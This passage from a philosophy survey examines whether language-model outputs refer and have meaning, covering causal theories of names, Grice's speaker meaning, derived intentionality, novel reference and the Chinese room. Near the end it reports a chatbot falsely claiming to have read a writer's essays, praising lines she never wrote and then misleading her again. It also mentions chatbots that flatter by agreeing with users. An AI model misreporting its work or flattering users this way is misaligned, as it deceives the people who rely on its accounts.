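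Ostertag starts from the idea that explaining something means explaining why it happened and some alternative did not. To explain why John and not José has a disease, we need something that John has and José lacks. The history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because nobody on Earth ever dealt with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever named contained oxygen, so the history connects the word to both.

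An externalist might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and never to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists' use varies too. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water, while one studying isotopes may need something more exact. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses by the right experts, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and abilities that history was supposed to replace.

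This is a good objection to the claim that history alone explains reference, but it is less clear that it counts against reference in LLMs. People settled long ago that "water" was a word for the liquid and not for one of its ingredients, and a model only has to inherit that result, however they reached it. Ostertag's other point is more damaging. In Kripke's account, a name passes along a causal chain only if each person who learns it intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag doubts that LLMs have such intentions, but accepts that if they do, or if reference turns out not to need this deference, their words could in principle refer.

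### Can design replace an intention?

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), tries to get round this obstacle while assuming that LLMs have no mental states. Kripke required an intention in order to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch argues that people need the intention only when they first learn a name. Afterwards they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. So a chain needs only something that connects a learner's future use of the name with other people's past use. An intention makes this connection in people, and an LLM's design can make it too, because developers build the model to use words just as they are used in its training texts.

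If Koch is right, names in a model's output inherit their reference from the training data. Koch extends this conclusion to words for natural and social kinds, such as "gold" and "money", which speakers pass on in much the same way. The conclusion doesn't cover everything that looks like a name, such as the title of the made-up vaccine study in Farina and Lavazza's paper, because no chain of past uses leads back to a real study.

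Green objects to the claim that LLMs use words in "just the same way" as their training texts do. The models represent words as vectors based on statistics, and nobody has established that people do anything similar. They also do different things with the words. A training text may record someone seeing a beach ball and calling it red, or someone apologising, and a model that cannot see or apologise is not doing the same thing when it produces those words. Green adds that Koch overlooks the possibility that each use of a name requires an intention, but an implicit one, like the intentions behind walking or eating. If a speaker sincerely said that she had no intention of referring to anyone by "Barack Obama", we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

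Koch later replied, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that the claim was never about psychology. Two systems can continue the same practice by different mechanisms, and a person who could not apologise could still refer to people by name. This seems right and answers most of what Green says about design, but the reply does not discuss the point about implicit intentions.

Koch then objects to Green's own view that sensitivity to grammar is enough for an LLM to produce real words with their usual meanings. Austin's definition of a phatic act requires uttering words *as* belonging to a language, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go", however good their grammar. Similarly, if Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random, without knowing that someone had that name, Koch would not have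 referred to that person, though Green's view seems to imply the opposite.

Green could answer that Koch didn't learn the made-up name from any language, whereas an LLM learned "Paris" from English. But that answer appeals to the history of the word, so Green would need at least part of Koch's account. Koch also needs to explain why, if design can take the place of an intention when a model borrows a name, it can't make the model's words count as words of English.

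Koch's argument would show only that names and kind terms in a model's sentence refer. Green's, if it worked, would show that every word in the sentence has its linguistic meaning, including words like "all", "not" and "might", which do not obviously refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the meaning of "and" or "but" consists entirely in its relations to other expressions, which a model can learn from text. "Paris" and "France" could then get their reference from history, and words like "and" could get their meaning from these relations, so no single theory would have to cover the whole sentence. Neither Koch nor Green argues that the model itself means something by the sentence. Koch has some sympathy with the idea that an LLM always refers to whatever its words refer to, but does not defend it, and Green takes no position on whether machines can assert or promise anything.

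## Communicative intention, intentionality and understanding

Whether a chatbot means anything by "The capital of France is Paris" depends on what speaker meaning requires. The usual starting point is the analysis that Paul Grice proposed in 1957 and later refined.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

In a standard version, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending that:

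1. an audience respond in a certain way, for instance by forming a belief;
2. the audience recognise that the speaker intends this;
3. the audience respond in that way at least partly because of this recognition.

Grice had examples to show why the first clause is not enough. Someone who secretly leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but means nothing by the handkerchief, because the plan fails if the detective notices the intention. Showing Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man can be quite open, yet the photograph would convince him whatever he thought anyone intended. If someone draws the scene instead, Mr X has to recognise what the artist is trying to tell him, so the drawing can have speaker meaning. (Grice later adjusted the first clause for cases like exam answers, where the examiner already knows the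 fact.)

To mean something by the Paris sentence in this way, a chatbot would have to intend the user to believe that Paris is the capital, partly by recognising that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Developers tune chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores texts by how well people would probably rate them. Nothing guarantees that the scores favour one proposition over another, and a flattering chatbot might just have learned to say "yes" to whatever the user suggests. The scores also reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the beliefs of the person asking. Stone and Stojnić also wonder what the requirement that recognising the intention should produce the belief would amount to in a system for scoring text.

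These arguments rely heavily on how training works, so Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies. Training that scores only texts could still produce a network that represents what the user believes, if doing so helped it score well. Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether chatbots track mental states or exploit shallow cues.

They also point out that, on many philosophical accounts, an intention commits an agent to a course of action and rules out some alternatives. A system that writes a plan and keeps to it through many steps looks more committed than one that answers a single question about Paris. But planning to finish a task is different from intending to convey a belief by getting a listener to recognise that intention, and there is much less evidence that chatbots have intentions of this second kind.

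### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and deny that a chatbot's sentences have even linguistic meaning. Their argument is short:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. LLMs do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of LLMs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases in which the speaker's intention seems to override everything else. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which would mean that "bat" stood for the animal. They make similar points about pronouns, "tall"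 (for a five-year-old or for a human being) and "boot", which can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English.

The intentions they require can be modest. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she has an implicit intention to talk about the animal, even if she couldn't describe it.

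The second premise is that LLMs lack even this. The software that splits text into tokens often breaks up words, and it gives "bat" the same vector whichever sense the writer had in mind. Developers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything inside it registers that its data are language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, and the memory leads to her answer. By contrast, they say, an LLM has only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

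The point about "bat" is true only of the vector the network starts with, before attention adjusts it for context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another near "din" and "awful". If a state associated with the animal sense helps cause a model to print "bat", that state looks rather like Sita's implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in countless ways. But this is the grounding problem again, and it arises for the states of Sita's brain too.

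In reply to externalists, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone who, like Luke, has read only one false sentence about Peano can refer to him. But they think she can do so only because she acquires a concept from reading it, which then guides her use of the name. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed a version of externalism that doesn't require such attitudes, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an LLM has one vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. On Cappelen and Dever's view, if most of the training text about the name came from a famous boxer's career, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection also overlooks the vectors that depend on context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more convincing when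 they argue that effects do not generally represent their causes, so a causal source isn't enough for reference.

Words like "and" give internalists, such as defenders of conceptual role semantics, their best case that LLMs mean something by their words. Anyone who infers "A and B" from A and B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", arguably means conjunction by "and", and a model's text may follow the same pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have this structure too, if its output is on only when both inputs are on. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B can already be true or false, and the dispute is about whether a model's sentences can be.

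Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers can learn facts from a chatbot, such as the capital of France, by treating its text as if a competent English speaker had written it. This gives the text an "ersatz meaning". Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot prints that a bat can. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. On this view there is no fact about what the chatbot's "bat" means, but the pretence often leads to true beliefs and even knowledge. They say this knowledge can't come from testimony, because nobody has testified, and they leave open how else to explain it.

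This does explain why chatbots are useful. It also means the reader can succeed only by relying on the convention that "bat" can mean the animal. Why, then, shouldn't that convention apply to the printed word itself?

### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić think that intentions do not fix literal meaning even in people. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The sentence is false, though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". On their account, the speaker used that word because the brain's language system selected it from a mental store of words acquired through a long chain of earlier uses. An LLM also selects items that it learned from earlier uses, so its "Paris" is the English word, with its usual meaning.

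Slips of the tongue are good evidence that a speaker does not need a separate intention for each word. But the person who said "rats" did intend to say something in English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require only that general intention.

Stone and Stojnić discuss the pronoun in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when it is clear that the speaker meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić favour the explanation that a rule of English matches the pronoun with the noun in the same position in the first clause. But some sentences allow several readings. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. If a chatbot produced such a sentence, Stone and Stojnić would still need something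 to settle which reading it has, presumably the process that generated it.

Grindrod also denies that each use of language needs an intention behind it. He borrows the philosopher Emma Borg's point that people's intentions may have been necessary to establish a linguistic convention without being necessary every time someone follows it. He then applies two existing theories of linguistic meaning to LLMs.

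One account comes from Gareth Evans, who held that a name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers of the practice can recognise the bearer and deal with it directly, and they add to the information. Consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that LLMs are consumers of every name they use. Their flexible answers to questions about Paris suggest that they have stored the information associated with the name, but they depend on people who have been there. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly to settle which of several people with the same name they were talking about. Grindrod drops this requirement, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would insist on, and suggests that later conversation could settle the matter instead.

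Ruth Millikan's theory needs less alteration. She explains meaning by the functions that keep a convention going. People continue to make statements, roughly, because statements tend to give hearers true beliefs, which benefits both speaker and hearer. Statements do this by corresponding to how things are, much as a honeybee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular statement has this function because it descends from earlier statements, whatever the speaker has in mind. Grindrod argues that an LLM's words belong to the same line of descent. People's reasons for using a word affect where it appears in the training text, and a good model picks up these patterns. An ant that happens to trace the word in the sand has not picked them up, and neither has a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one.

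Grindrod admits that a word's function helps to explain an LLM's use of the word very differently from how it helps to explain a person's use. He also leaves open what fixes the reference of words like "that" in a chatbot's output, because theories that don't rely on intentions often appeal to pointing or to what people can see.

### Can designers supply the intentionality?

A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people make and use thermometers to measure it. This is derived intentionality, whereas a person's thoughts are usually assumed to have original intentionality.

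*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names in a chatbot's output refer because of its designers' intentions. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel". The message is for one of them in particular, although no employee was thinking of him, because general intentions that the bank shares with its customers are enough for this. Similarly, the designers of ChatGPT set out to make something that would give true answers to questions, and they succeeded.

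The essay rejects Koch's view that names in an LLM's output inherit their reference through chains of use. It argues that training treats posts only as data about sequences of words, like counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's output about how it works, which at best repeats what people have published about it.

Stone and Stojnić think that designers' intentions can explain the meaning of an automatic weather report, because engineers decide how the program turns data into sentences. Nobody at OpenAI decided that "those pieces" would refer to a particular user's essays. But a general intention can cover cases nobody foresaw. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that a very precise thermometer can report a temperature no one has thought about.

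Their own objection is that two teams might build the same LLM, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful. A defender of derived intentionality could accept this result, since one of two identical dials might be a thermometer and the other an ornament. Another difficulty is that designers who intend a chatbot to give true answers in English rely on "Paris" already having a reference in English. Their intentions may help make the output count as English, but they do not replace the history of the word.

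### The novel reference problem

Lederman and Mahowald examine what they call bibliotechnism, the idea that LLMs are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, that pass on what people have written. If this is right, an LLM's text can have only derivative meaning, as a photocopy does.

New sentences are not a serious problem for this view. A program that swaps names in existing sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because both the name and the structure come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that LLMs do something similar on a larger scale, since they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

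Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but a very different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, training on them would produce the same model, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to intelligibility. But the community can understand both its own texts and the model's output, so the example changes what the words mean without making them any less intelligible.

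New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person, so that they could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model could not have copied the reference. In a second task, an LLM draws a new picture with keyboard characters, then names and describes parts of it, so the things named are new as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do these tasks and ask what would follow.

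They consider whether human intentions might still enter through the people who rate answers, the designers, the user or the reader, and find problems with each. For instance, models without human feedback could probably play the game well enough, and a program generating random prompts might produce the instructions by chance. They consider the reader the most promising option, but a theory based on readers has trouble distinguishing the model's text from identical marks made by the wind.

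The simpler hypothesis is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this hypothesis also predicts how the model will answer further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that LLMs have these states.

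Stone and Stojnić question whether the example requires an intention to refer to Robespierre. If a friend wrote the same clues while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and had misremembered the history, they say the text would still be about Robespierre. This is debatable, because Luke's message about Peano was about Peano even though it was true only of Gödel, and the friend may likewise have been talking about Barras and got the facts wrong. However, "Marion Starlight", unlike "Peano", had no history to fix its reference, so the clues may have to fix it.

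Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, an intention might still be the best explanation of the model's behaviour. But Lederman and Mahowald do not claim much for LLMs. They think that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and intentions too, and they allow that LLMs may have no semantic understanding.

### From the Chinese room to the inside of a model

The best-known argument that a computer could use language perfectly without understanding it is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a book of rules in English for responding to Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker might have written, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding,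 since in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs one.

Many critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside it does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Someone with enough time could carry out an LLM's calculations by hand and print the Paris sentence without learning anything about France. But someone who calculated the activity of every neuron in a French speaker's brain wouldn't learn French either. Searle accepted this and denied that such a simulation would understand anything. Those who think understanding depends on how a system is organised will want to know what the calculations are doing.

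*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, assembles evidence about whether these models understand. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections. One of their main examples is a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers trained a second network to break down Claude's internal activity into a few active features from a very large set. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The researchers then forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude would ordinarily say that it had none, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes and does not merely accompany mentions of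 the bridge.

In other experiments, researchers interfered with different parts of a network and found that much of the recall of facts happens in layers that process each token separately, often at the tokens that name the subject. Later tokens can then draw on the result. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified picture, activity representing the Golden Gate Bridge passes through learned connections and produces activity representing San Francisco. If a model connects France with Paris in the same way, it has more than a memorised sentence, because the connection can help it answer questions worded in many different ways.

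Researchers still dispute how reliably the method used in the bridge study identifies the features a model actually uses. Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that models combine these mechanisms with memorised passages and shallow shortcuts, so evidence of understanding in one task may not carry over to another. Searle could accept all the findings and still deny that the models understand. Anyone answering him has to defend the assumption that the right organisation is enough for understanding.

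Tortoreto raises a different kind of objection, that LLMs are not answerable for what they say. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that illustrates this. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading every word, and it praised lines she had not written. When its claims proved false, it promised a full and honest response, then misleadingly implied that it had read some of the other essays.

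Stone and Stojnić think the falsity of such statements is a reason to believe they have meaning. Tortoreto could accept that and ask who was answerable for them. ChatGPT produced the words of someone taking responsibility and went on as before. But human liars do this too and remain answerable, so bad conduct alone cannot show that answerability is missing. Other people can remember a liar's promises, demand an explanation and withdraw their trust. Much of this depends on social arrangements, which makes it less clear that the obstacle for LLMs lies in their architecture, as Tortoreto believes. Lavazza's apology example avoids this difficulty because Jamie has to face Kia's reply.
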